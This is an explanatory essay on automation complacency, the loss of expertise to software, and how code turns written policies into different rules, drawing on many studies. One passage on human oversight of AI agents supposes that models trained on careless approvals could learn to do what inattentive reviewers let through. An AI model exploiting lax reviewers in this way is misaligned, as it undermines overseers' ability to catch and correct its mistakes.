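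After the fourth block, people with the alternating software caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People with the constant software caught far fewer throughout. When the researchers shut the automation off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 14 malfunctions or only 9. Software that misses seven malfunctions in ten minutes hardly works well, so a good record does not fully explain why people stopped looking. The researchers had predicted that steadiness would matter because they thought people form a view of a machine early on and stop revising it if the machine doesn't change. The experiment had only 24 people across its conditions, so it could have missed a moderate effect of reliability. But if the result holds, a mediocre filter that has behaved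 the same way for months could get less scrutiny than a better one whose performance visibly varies.

When monitoring was their only task, the participants in the 1993 paper detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or not. Complacency therefore seems to depend on competing work. A privacy manager who glances at the log between contract negotiations is more at risk than one who sets aside half an hour to read it. The sessions in the study lasted half an hour, so the result does not contradict Bainbridge's point about longer watches.

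Researchers dispute how far such findings apply to professionals at work. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize a meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared degrees of automation (DOA). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people perform worse when the automation failed. This trade-off is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. A 2019 study by Jamieson and Skraaning tested trained nuclear operators and found no such trade-off.

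Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure in the nuclear study was a valve in the plant, while the support system, which the researchers had automated to different degrees, kept working. A system that helps people deal with a fault should not be expected to make them worse at it. They also suspect that eight crews per condition were too few, and consider the question open. The privacy manager falls between the two sides of this dispute, being a professional, unlike most laboratory participants, but having to notice a failure in the automation itself.

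### Rare violations are easier to miss

Someone who does look may still miss a violation because violations are rare, and people tend to miss a higher share of targets when targets are rare. This tendency is called the *prevalence effect*. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made under uncertainty, explains how it can happen without any loss of skill or effort.

An employee who has to report attacks among ordinary emails must judge each email by how suspicious it looks. Attacks look more suspicious on average, but some look innocent and some ordinary emails look suspicious, so she needs a threshold above which she reports an email. A doubtful email has a fair chance of being an attack when attacks are common, but is almost certainly harmless when they are rare. If she wants to make few mistakes, she will therefore demand more evidence before reporting an email when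 attacks are rare.

Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary emails and on 3 for attacks. The employee wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed attacks and false alarms equally. If p is the share of emails that are attacks, her best threshold is 1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p)/3.

| Share of emails that are attacks | Best threshold | Attacks she misses | Ordinary emails she reports | Missed attacks per 1,000 emails |
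|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.96 | 15% | 2.5% | 30 |
| 5% | 2.48 | 30% | 0.7% | 15 |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% | 5 |

She can tell attacks from ordinary emails equally well in every row, and only her threshold changes. If she minded missed attacks more than false alarms, she would set the threshold lower in every row, but it would still rise as attacks became rarer.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for this effect in a simulation of clerical work. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. However, each participant at that rate received only three attacks, so the result rests on few events.

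Sawyer and Hancock infer that filters create a "prevalence paradox", in which removing more attacks makes the remaining ones rarer and people more likely to miss each one. They also consider how someone could deliberately use this effect to make an adversary's staff less alert.

A better filter can still do more good than harm. In the table, cutting attacks from 20% to 1% of emails more than triples the share of attacks the employee misses, but successful attacks fall from 30 to 5 per 1,000 emails. Even if she missed every attack, only 10 would succeed. A better filter lets more attacks succeed only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than attacks fall, for instance if attacks halve while the miss rate goes from 15% to 40%. The more likely harm is that the firm will count on its staff to catch 85% of the attacks that get past the filter, when they may catch only about half.

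Other studies leave it uncertain how strong the effect is in ordinary email. Sawyer reports in *Cyber Vigilance* that people did worse at a cyber-defence task when signals were rarer and when events came faster. But Wei's master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (2023), failed to replicate the email result using real emails, a larger and more realistic set than the original study's. Wei randomly assigned people to see 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% phishing emails. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of phishing emails they missed, their threshold for calling an email phishing, or their ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails. However, Wei did not account for participants' fluency in English, and the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

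Rarity may even have the opposite effect. *A Phish Scale*, by Steves, Greene and Theofanos, contrasts the prevalence paradox with experiments by Levari and colleagues, in which people often widened a category as examples of it became scarce. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. Steves and her colleagues find it plausible that the same could happen with phishing, and call for research to reconcile the findings. A privacy manager who reacted this way would keep catching violations but would also start counting harmless attachments as violations. The manager's idea of the rule would then become broader than the written rule, most easily where the wording is vague, as in a ban on sharing "sensitive" files.

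### When not checking makes sense

Not checking can be a reasonable choice. Moray and Inagaki argue in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures do not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch has to divide attention among them, and should look only occasionally at a part that rarely fails. Even an ideal monitor will therefore miss some failures. To call somebody complacent, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

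*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* offers a way to test for complacency in a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, the best way to divide attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. That fits with complacency, but these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

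The firm can calculate whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose the filter wrongly lets through one message in 1,000, each mistake costs the firm $5,000, and a manager who checks a message has an 80% chance of catching a mistake. Checking one message is then worth an average of 1/1,000 × $5,000 × 0.8 = $4. If the check takes $6 worth of the manager's time, the firm loses an average of $2 per check. The prevalence effect makes checking even less worthwhile, because if the rarity of mistakes lowers the chance of catching one to 40%, the check is worth only $2. Checking can also interfere with other work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which the operator performed worse with a computer aid, because he or she made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well.

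The sum is right as far as it goes, and it explains why a competent manager might stop reading the log without being lazy or careless. But it includes only one benefit of a check, the chance of stopping a mistake in that message. Checking also maintains the manager's knowledge of the rule, because the manager sees which files clinics ask for, where the exceptions lie and how salespeople describe their work. If that knowledge is worth more than $2 a check, the $6 check is worth making. Its value is hard to estimate, and the first fifty messages surely teach more than the next five thousand, so this is a reason to check only some of the messages.

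The sum also leaves out that software tends to repeat its mistakes. A filter that cannot read a new file format will miss every file in that format. If catching one mistake lets the firm prevent nine more like it, the check is worth $40 instead of $4. The manager can also find a repeated mistake without checking every message. Suppose a fault lets through 50 messages, and the manager checks a random tenth of all messages and recognizes 80% of the mistakes among them. The chance of finding at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.92^50, or about 98%, at an average cost of 60 cents per message. This assumes that the manager knows the rule well enough to recognize the mistake. A manager who misreads the rule in the same way the filter misapplies it could check all 50 and approve every one.

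Finally, the calculation treats the error rate as known and fixed. At $6 a check, checking pays once the filter makes more than 1.5 mistakes per 1,000 messages, so a modest rise in the error rate would make checking worthwhile. A manager who never checks is unlikely to notice the rise, and occasional checks reveal it only slowly. If the rate doubled to 2 per 1,000, there would still be a 20% chance of finding no mistakes in 1,000 checks. A firm that decides not to check therefore needs another way to learn that the error rate has changed, such as complaints from clinics, which silent enforcement also makes less likely.

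### People overseeing AI

People who oversee AI systems may have much more to check. Mitchell and colleagues review research on supervising AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human involvement. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. In one study in the review, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

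These shortcuts may be complacency, or they may be a sensible use of limited time. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how often the plans and tests misled the developers and how serious the resulting mistakes were. The review is a position paper without new data, and some of its evidence comes from users' own accounts. It also describes a possible feedback loop. AI developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if careless approvals become training data, a later model may learn to do what inattentive reviewers let through.

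Spanish police officers seem to show this inattention when they use VioGén, an interior ministry system that estimates the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The Eticas Foundation's external audit of the system (2022) reported that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. VioGén is a risk-scoring tool, not an AI agent, but its officers, like people who oversee agents, must decide whether to accept what the software produces.

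A high rate of agreement with the software doesn't by itself show that officers check it carefully, because careful and careless officers can agree with it equally often. Suppose the software scores 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Officers who find and correct those 50 agree with it 95% of the time and leave no errors. Officers who change 50 scores at random also agree 95% of the time, but on average they change only two or three of the wrong scores and make 47 or 48 correct ones wrong. That leaves about 95 errors, nearly twice as many as the software made. If the software had made no errors, 95% agreement would be too low.

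A better measure is how often officers disagree when the score is wrong. In the example, the careful officers do so every time and the random ones 5% of the time. This is harder to measure, since a high score may lead the police to protect someone and so prevent the violence that would have confirmed it. To get around this, researchers could have officers assess a sample of cases before seeing the score, then let them revise their assessments after seeing it. If officers abandon well-founded assessments whenever the software disagrees, that is evidence of automation bias, whatever the overall rate of agreement.

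## How expertise in the rules is lost or never acquired

Reading the filter's log does little good if the privacy manager does not know the rule well enough to recognize a mistake. The manager may have lost that knowledge through skill erosion, also called deskilling, or may never have learned the rule. A former expert may need only a refresher, while someone who never learned has to start from the beginning and may not realize there is anything to learn.

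### The accountants at AccComp

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm where some employees lost their expertise in the rules and others never acquired it. The firm, which the paper calls AccComp, is in Northern Europe and has nearly 1,000 employees. One of its units keeps the accounts of other companies, including energy companies that own a lot of expensive equipment. The accountants must calculate how much value each asset loses every year, and the tax rules for this differ from the accounting rules.

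Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, while the tax rules let it deduct 25% of the remaining value each year. After two years, the accounts show €20,000 of depreciation and the tax returns show €43,750. An accountant has to record the difference of €23,750. If nobody does, the two sets of figures no longer reconcile, and after several years the cause is hard to trace. The law and the tax authority give little practical guidance on this, so accountants learn it mainly by doing it.

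In 2008, AccComp adopted a program that the study calls FAMSyst. (This name and those of the staff are pseudonyms.) The accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated the depreciation, recorded the differences and produced a report that looked just like the tax authority's own form. When the law changed, the vendor updated the program. Errors had been frequent, and once they stopped, the accountants had to write to the tax authority much less often to explain how they applied the rules. The authority still asked an occasional question, but FAMSyst provided the answer. One accountant, Mary, recalled pasting it into her reply without thinking much about it.

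FAMSyst showed the steps behind a figure when users pressed F1, and it notified them of changes in the law and the reasons for them, but the accountants rarely looked at this information. AccComp also made one accountant the "key user", who attended outside training and passed the knowledge on to the others. The firm encouraged the others to attend such training too but did not require it, and nobody tested what they knew. Amy, another accountant, often stopped listening during the internal sessions because the content was already "thought out behind the software". AccComp's manuals, training and software explanations therefore did not make up for the lost practice, as premise 3 predicts.

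In 2015, managers who wanted fewer separate systems replaced FAMSyst and the main accounting software with a single product that had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user, unhappy with the decision, soon left the firm, taking much of the remaining expertise. Some months later, the tax authority and clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because FAMSyst had always done it and the accountants did not know that anyone had to.

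*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same case, describes how this step disappeared. The accountants asked for certain features in the new system but could not list everything they needed, because they did not know everything the old one did. One of them remembered talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm decided to leave out. That feature recorded the differences, which then went unrecorded for two years. Of the six parts of understanding, the accountants lacked the most basic, knowing that the rule exists. A manual is little help here, because people don't look up a rule they have never heard of.

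AccComp called in the vendor's consultants, who traced the missing differences and corrected the reports in time to avoid sanctions. The accountants opened old client files in an offline copy of FAMSyst and worked backwards from its figures to the rules behind them. They also studied tax law, solved example cases in workshops and wrote their own instructions, and this time managers made training mandatory. By mid-2017 their knowledge was clearly improving. The firm could reverse the loss only because people outside it still knew the rules and the old program's records had survived.

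News coverage has simplified the case. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, published in *Nature*, Lenharo (2026) writes that the accountants had used the software for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The 2018 paper also says "over a decade", but the fuller 2023 study dates the adoption to 2008 and gives seven years of use. "Forgotten" describes Sue, who had long experience with fixed assets and lost some of her knowledge, better than Amy, who had not done this work before FAMSyst arrived and so had little to forget. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use "skill erosion" for both.

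Even if Sue had remembered everything, some of her knowledge would have gone out of date, because the tax rules change almost every year. If a tenth of them changed each year, only 48% of what she knew in 2008 would still have applied seven years later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats having a skill and still forming it as states that a person can be in for a particular subject at a particular time. An expert who stops following a changing rule becomes a beginner in the parts that have changed.

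### How reliance grows

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used a diagram of feedback loops to explain why nobody stopped the decline. In a balancing loop, a change sets off effects that counteract it, while in a reinforcing loop the effects make the change larger.

| Loop | Chain of effects |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness (balancing) | Work is hard → people attend to it closely → they gain skill → the work gets easier |
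| Reliance (balancing) | Work is hard → people hand it to software → the work gets easier |
| Individual skill erosion (reinforcing) | People rely on software → they grow complacent → they attend less closely → they lose skill → the work becomes harder for them → they rely on software more |
| Organizational skill erosion (reinforcing) | People rely on software → the organization performs better → managers grow complacent → they stop enforcing training → employees attend less closely and lose skill → they rely on software more |

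Attention and software both make hard work easier, but software helps at once, while attention helps gradually, by building skill. The researchers borrowed this pattern from the management writer Peter Senge, whose model covers cases such as drinking coffee to cope with too little sleep. The coffee works immediately and makes it easier to put off getting more sleep.

The organizational loop explains why AccComp's managers let their precautions lapse. They had appointed a key user because they saw some need to keep expertise in the firm. But the reports were correct and the accountants had time for other work, so there was no obvious business case for making everyone train. The dental-software firm would face the same difficulty after a year without a leak. A manager who wanted to give 200 salespeople an hour of training on the records rule would have to justify spending 200 working hours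 to prevent a problem nobody had seen.

One link in the individual loop is doubtful. Losing skill makes the work harder only for someone who has to do it by hand, and nobody did while FAMSyst was running. The accountants would not have felt any extra burden that pushed them to rely on it more. AccComp also eventually dropped the program, although a firm that relied on it more and more should have kept it. The managers could drop it because they did not realize how much the accountants depended on it. The case therefore looks less like a spiral than a slow, unnoticed loss of skill whose effects appeared all at once when the program was dropped.

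The researchers conducted 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at the vendor and one at an association of accounting firms. Only four had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The interviews began after FAMSyst had gone, so nobody tested the accountants' knowledge before or during its use. People struggling with a new system may also exaggerate how capable they used to be. The study had no similar firm that kept working by hand for comparison. The unrecorded differences are the best evidence, because they were an actual failure and do not rest on anyone's opinion of their own skill. Four people from two other accounting companies later found the model convincing, but they had already read a summary of it and did not test it.

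FAMSyst also differs from the email filter because it applied rules for the accountants and did not block anything they tried to do. The accountants are most like the dental-software firm's sales manager, who used to review messages by hand and would have to do so again if the filter were removed.

### Auditors and technology dominance

AccComp fits the *theory of technology dominance*, which the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed in 1998. The theory concerns professionals who make decisions with the help of software that contains expert knowledge. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) sets out the theory's eight propositions. Four of them predict that beginners will rely on the software because they have little else to go on, and that experienced people will rely on it when the task is complex, they know the program,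 and its decision process roughly matches their own.

Two more propositions are that the software improves the decisions of people whose expertise matches the expertise built into it, and that it can mislead beginners, who cannot tell whether its answer is reasonable. The last two are that continued use erodes people's abilities in the field, and that a profession's knowledge grows more slowly if the whole profession depends on such software for long enough.

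According to Sutton and colleagues, abilities erode in two ways: experts lose skills they stop using, and beginners no longer get the practice that the job once provided and that made people experts. The second way means an organization can lose knowledge even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a tenth of the managers who review messages leave each year, and their replacements have only worked with the filter. The share who have applied the rule by hand falls to 59% after five years, 35% after ten and 12% after twenty.

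Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, looked for such effects among auditors at three major international firms. Each firm had its own software, and some gave more help with decisions than others. The researchers asked the auditors to list, without using the software, the main business risks for clients in an industry they knew. As predicted, auditors who normally used less supportive software listed more of the relevant risks. A similar test at the dental-software firm would ask sales managers to name, without help, the kinds of records that must not leave the firm.

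However, the study covered only three firms, so differences between the auditors may come from their employers rather than the software. The auditors who listed more risks may have worked for a firm that trained them better or gave them more varied clients. A firm may also have chosen more supportive software because its auditors knew less. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and its evidence as preliminary. They measured knowledge only once, so the study cannot show whether the auditors with more support had forgotten the risks or never learned them.

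An experiment that Sutton and colleagues describe avoids the problem of comparing employers. McCall, Arnold and Sutton (2008) taught one group of management accountants with a computer system that made information easy to find, while another group searched printed materials. The computer group did better on projects during the course. Several weeks later, when neither group had any materials to consult, the computer group remembered less and performed worse, apparently because the slower search through print had helped the other group retain more.

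Some audit software enforces rules much as the email filter does. In *A big 4 firm's use of information technology*, Dowling and Leech (2014) studied a system that one of the four largest accounting firms had designed in response to stricter regulation, which guided audit teams to comply with the firm's methodology and with auditing standards. According to *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2018), new auditors felt they knew far more with the system than they would have without it, while experienced auditors found it restrictive. One complaint was that the system made reviewers sign off every minor document before they could turn to the high-risk areas.

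If new auditors mistake knowledge supplied by the software for their own, they have no reason to study the standards. They would also sincerely say in a survey that they understood the rules. An organization that wants to know what its staff have learned therefore has to test them without the software, as Dowling, Leech and Moroney did.

### Which skills fade first

Research on pilots suggests that people lose knowledge of rules early. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and then tested them. Their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls had held up surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations.

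*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports how 16 working airline pilots performed in a Boeing 747-400 simulator when researchers switched off various systems. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even though only two of them ever practised without the main aids. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with tasks that required thought, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and spotting failed instruments after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings.

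When pilots steered by hand along a route in the flight computer, they sometimes strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, and those errors averaged less than 1,000 feet. When they had to navigate without the computer, they strayed more than 300 feet in 5 of 32 cases, and those errors averaged 4,686 feet. All of the pilots could hold an altitude, so an error that large probably means that the pilot lost track of what the aircraft was supposed to do next.

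All 16 pilots had received considerable training in the older method of navigation, but none still practised it without referring to the computer's route. Skill erosion is therefore a more likely explanation than failure to learn. But Casner and colleagues had no scores from the years when the pilots used the method regularly, so nobody knows how much skill they had lost.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at the thinking tasks. Overall, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without aids. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation does. But the study had only 16 pilots, and some may have done worse because they were less attentive in general.

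Applying the records rule is a thinking task, because the sales manager has to remember what the rule covers, notice that the auditors' request is unusual, and know what to do next. If the pilots are a guide, the manager will still click through the approval screen quickly long after forgetting when to approve. Regulators also require recent practice from pilots, who cannot fly under instrument rules after six months without flying. But few employees have to show that they have recently applied a company policy.

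### Newer evidence from AI

The best-known recent evidence of skill erosion comes from medicine. Yuichi Mori and his co-authors studied physicians in Poland who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The physicians began using an AI system that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, but had it only on some days. Lenharo reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived. In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they performed without it was 22.4%, about a fifth lower.

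The study was observational, so the patients may have differed. If the physicians tended to use the AI for patients at higher risk, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Even if the patients were alike, three months is a short time to forget something practised 2,000 times. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of knowledge, and it might pass if the AI were permanently removed. A missed adenoma is equally serious for the patient either way, but an organization would need a different remedy for each problem.

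The clearest evidence of failure to learn is a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) at the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 software engineers a coding task. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half were also told to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On*, another 2026 paper, this gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and the AI group did not finish significantly faster. Because the engineers were assigned to the groups at random, the difference is unlikely to reflect prior ability.

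Lenharo notes that the AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code. Auditing a rule requires the same kind of ability, because the auditor has to see where the software fails to do what the policy was meant to do. Engineers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest of all, but they chose to delegate and may have been the ones who found the task hardest. The trial covered only one task, so it cannot show whether the gap would grow or close over months of work.

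*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help at a high price, a low price or not at all, and then alone again. Their average score rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 where help was expensive and by 1.32 where it was cheap. All three groups improved, so none lost skill, but the group with cheap help seems to have learned less. Even by a lenient statistical test, though, chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one between 1.95 and 1.32 up to one time in ten.

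Other studies have found that people keep or gain skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes research on 5,172 customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. When it was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it kept some of the improvement. They seem to have learned techniques that stronger colleagues already used. The research covered one kind of work at one firm, and the outages are weak evidence of what agents would remember after a year without the assistant.

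An experiment with nearly 1,000 school mathematics students, also described by Tsipursky, gave a different result. An unrestricted chatbot raised scores in practice sessions by 48% but lowered them by 17% in a later exam without AI. A tutor designed to make students engage with the problems did not lower exam scores. Tsipursky's tentative explanation, which neither study tested, is that a support agent can revise a suggestion and see how the customer reacts, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice.

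If the explanation is right, the support agents are evidence that automation doesn't always erode skill. They don't weaken the worry about invisible enforcement, because they saw every suggestion and decided whether to use it, while the accountants at AccComp saw a finished form. A salesperson whose work passes through a silent filter gets neither the example nor the feedback.

People may also replace one kind of knowledge with another. In their review of earlier research, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite a study by Sayed, which found no loss of skill among employees who used large business-management systems, and one by Orellana, which found that users came to know less about the task and more about the software. A privacy manager who configures the filter may similarly learn a lot about how it treats different attachments. Knowing the enforced rule in this way helps the manager predict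 what the filter will do, but not decide whether a clinic ought to receive a particular file.

### When losing knowledge does no harm

People have lost many skills to machines without regretting it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention cursive writing, which typing replaced, and changing gears by hand. Keeping up a useless skill takes time that people could spend on a useful one. Even at AccComp, the accountants' ignorance might never have caused trouble if the firm had kept FAMSyst. For seven years, the program made fewer mistakes than the accountants had made without it, and the trouble started only when the firm took it away. Their team leader, John, regretted that decision, and the accountants asked for the automation back.

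This objection is right when nobody will have to do the work without the machine and nobody remains responsible for judging whether the machine does it correctly. Driving an automatic car meets both conditions. If the gearbox fails, the driver usually notices, and a mechanic repairs it, so the driver doesn't need to know how gears work.

AccComp met neither condition. Firms change their software for many reasons, so its accountants could not count on always having FAMSyst. Their ignorance also made the change worse, because they could not warn the managers about a function they did not know they needed. They remained legally responsible for the reports, although an accountant who cannot judge a report has no way of knowing whether the software got it right. In Finland, where AccComp is based, incorrect tax reporting can lead to higher taxes for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for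 the accountant, according to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues.

The law could instead hold the vendor responsible for the calculations. That would be reasonable, and the accountants would then no longer need to remember how to do them. People are often responsible for things they do not fully understand. A landlord, for example, is responsible for a building's wiring, but needs an electrician to call and enough knowledge to realize when to call one. AccComp could turn to the vendor's consultants, but for two years its accountants did not know that they had anything to ask about.

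An accountant in that position therefore doesn't need to keep full expertise. She can let the program do the arithmetic, but she needs to know which steps the law requires and roughly what a plausible result looks like. Carol, who ran the unit and knew the subject well, once asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant answered that they came from the FAMSyst report.

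The privacy manager's responsibility is harder to pass on. A vendor can be responsible for whether the filter catches what the firm told it to catch, but only the firm can decide what it should catch. The manager's knowledge of the rule's purpose and exceptions therefore stays useful as long as the firm might want to change the rule. The salespeople have less need to remember it, at least for messages that the filter checks.

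## The gap between the written rule and the rule a machine enforces

A privacy manager who remembers every word of the customer-records policy still knows only the written rule. The filter enforces the conditions its programmer gave it, which can differ from the policy in ways that neither the manager nor the programmer intended. Once software applies a rule, "understanding the rule" can therefore mean knowing what the policy requires of people or knowing what the software will do with a particular message, and an auditor needs to know both.

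### From one sentence to a working filter

Suppose the firm's policy reads, "Do not send customer records to addresses outside the firm, except invoices to our auditors." A programmer has to turn this into conditions a computer can check. The policy doesn't define a customer record, because the people who wrote it knew roughly what they meant. The programmer needs an exact definition, so she decides that an attachment is a customer record if it contains at least ten email addresses from the customer database. This catches long lists of email addresses and lets through ordinary correspondence, but it also lets through a list of nine customers, or a list of two hundred with phone numbers instead of email addresses.

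"Outside the firm" looks easier to program. The programmer treats an address as outside if the part after the @ sign isn't the firm's own domain name. By this test, the freelance analyst counts as inside the firm once somebody gives him a guest account. The clinics count as outside, so a dental chain with fifteen branches cannot get a list of its own branch managers. Whoever wrote the policy never meant to forbid that, so they never thought to write an exception.

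The software implements the exception for auditors differently from the written rule. It cannot easily identify invoices, so the programmer exempts everything sent to the audit firm's domain. If the company changes auditors, the exemption still applies to the old firm, and not the new one, until somebody edits the filter.

| Question the code must answer | Choice the privacy manager never sees | Result |
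|---|---|---|
| What is a customer record? | At least ten email addresses from the customer database | A list of nine customers goes out |
| What is outside the firm? | Any address without the firm's domain | A guest account puts the freelancer inside |
| What may the auditors have? | Anything | The auditors can receive the whole customer list |
| Where does the filter look? | In attachments only | A list pasted into the message goes out |
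| What if a file will not open? | Send it | A locked spreadsheet goes out |
| What if some recipients are inside and some outside? | Remove the file for all of them | Colleagues lose a file they were entitled to |

The privacy manager approves a summary that reads "removes customer records sent outside the firm, auditors exempt." The summary is a fair description of this filter, but it fits many others equally well. If each of the six questions had only two reasonable answers, it would fit 2^6 = 64 different filters. The programmer could have asked the manager about any of these choices, but only if she noticed she was making it.

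A test of what people know about the rule now has to cover the written policy and the filter separately, because the correct answers can differ. For example, the policy forbids a salesperson from sending the analyst a list of nine customers, but the filter allows it. A salesperson who had learned the rule only by watching the filter would wrongly say that the policy permits the list, and the privacy manager would wrongly say that the filter blocks it.

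### Colorado's incorrect rules

Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. The system helps decide who qualifies for food stamps and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

One of these rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. Another denied it to pregnant women, contrary to federal law. A third did not count phone bills as an expense for households seeking food stamps. The system also made errors in people's favour, such as approving food stamps for college students who worked less than the required twenty hours a week. These errors may last longer, because a student who gets food stamps by mistake has no reason to complain,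 while a cancer patient who loses her insurance is likely to.

The programmers probably did not mean to change the law. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), wrong rules in benefits systems came more often from mistake or inattention than from intent. Sometimes the rule resulted from an omission. Florida required people to apply for benefits through an online form, and in 2005 the form's menu had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child. State law entitled such relatives to apply, as Citron explains, but staff could not help them because there was no other way to apply. Florida agreed to fix the form after a lawsuit.

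In Colorado, county workers reviewed the system's recommendations and issued the decisions. Some clearly recognized the errors, because they entered fictitious data to get around them. This helped their applicants but left records in which a wrong rule seemed to have produced the right result. Even publicizing an error did not guarantee a quick correction. The *Denver Post* reported on the cancer rule in May 2005, but the state did not correct it until March 2007.

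Citron took the 900 rules from the system's release notes, which list corrections, so the count leaves out any errors that nobody had found. She does not report how many rules the system contained, so the count does not show what proportion were wrong. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations in this period, though some may have come from bad data rather than bad rules. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 because of errors in processing food stamps.

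Benefits law is much longer and more complicated than a company's policy on customer records, so a firm should expect far fewer wrong rules. But Colorado's errors were also more likely to be discovered, because the law was public, applicants had a lot to lose, and a legal centre sued on their behalf. None of this applies to a salesperson whose attachment disappears.

Organizations can also close the gap by changing the policy to suit the software. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts, where technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. The written and enforced rules then match, whether or not the policy is a good one.

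### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Colorado's programmers had to translate a difficult body of law. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues, describes an experiment with a simple law, in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. They had two weeks, a record of a commuter's actual speeds from the car's on-board computer, and the speed limits along the route. Each wrote a program to issue mock tickets.

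The researchers told one group to implement the "letter of the law" and another to implement its intent. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, gives 498 tickets for the letter-of-the-law group and one for the intent group, presumably as averages, since everyone wrote a separate program. The drive took 66 minutes, so the letter-of-the-law group's figure amounts to a ticket about every eight seconds, although the driver rarely exceeded the limit and never by more than 10 miles per hour.

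Much of the difference comes from how to count offences, which a police officer with a speed gun doesn't have to decide. If a car's computer records the speed once a second and the driver stays slightly above the limit for five minutes, a program could count one offence or 300. The programmers also had to decide how much speeding to tolerate. Even with cruise control set exactly at the limit, the car exceeded it on hilly stretches, so a program without any tolerance would fine people for something they could hardly avoid.

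The contrast between 498 tickets and one overstates how much programmers disagree when left alone, because the two groups had different instructions. But legislatures don't usually say whether a speed limit should be enforced by its letter or its intent, so somebody has to choose. The programmers were students with no legal training, and a real police force would presumably have tested the programs before fining anyone. The researchers thought that careful specification and rigorous testing could keep the variation down. Afterwards they asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under the systems they had built. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

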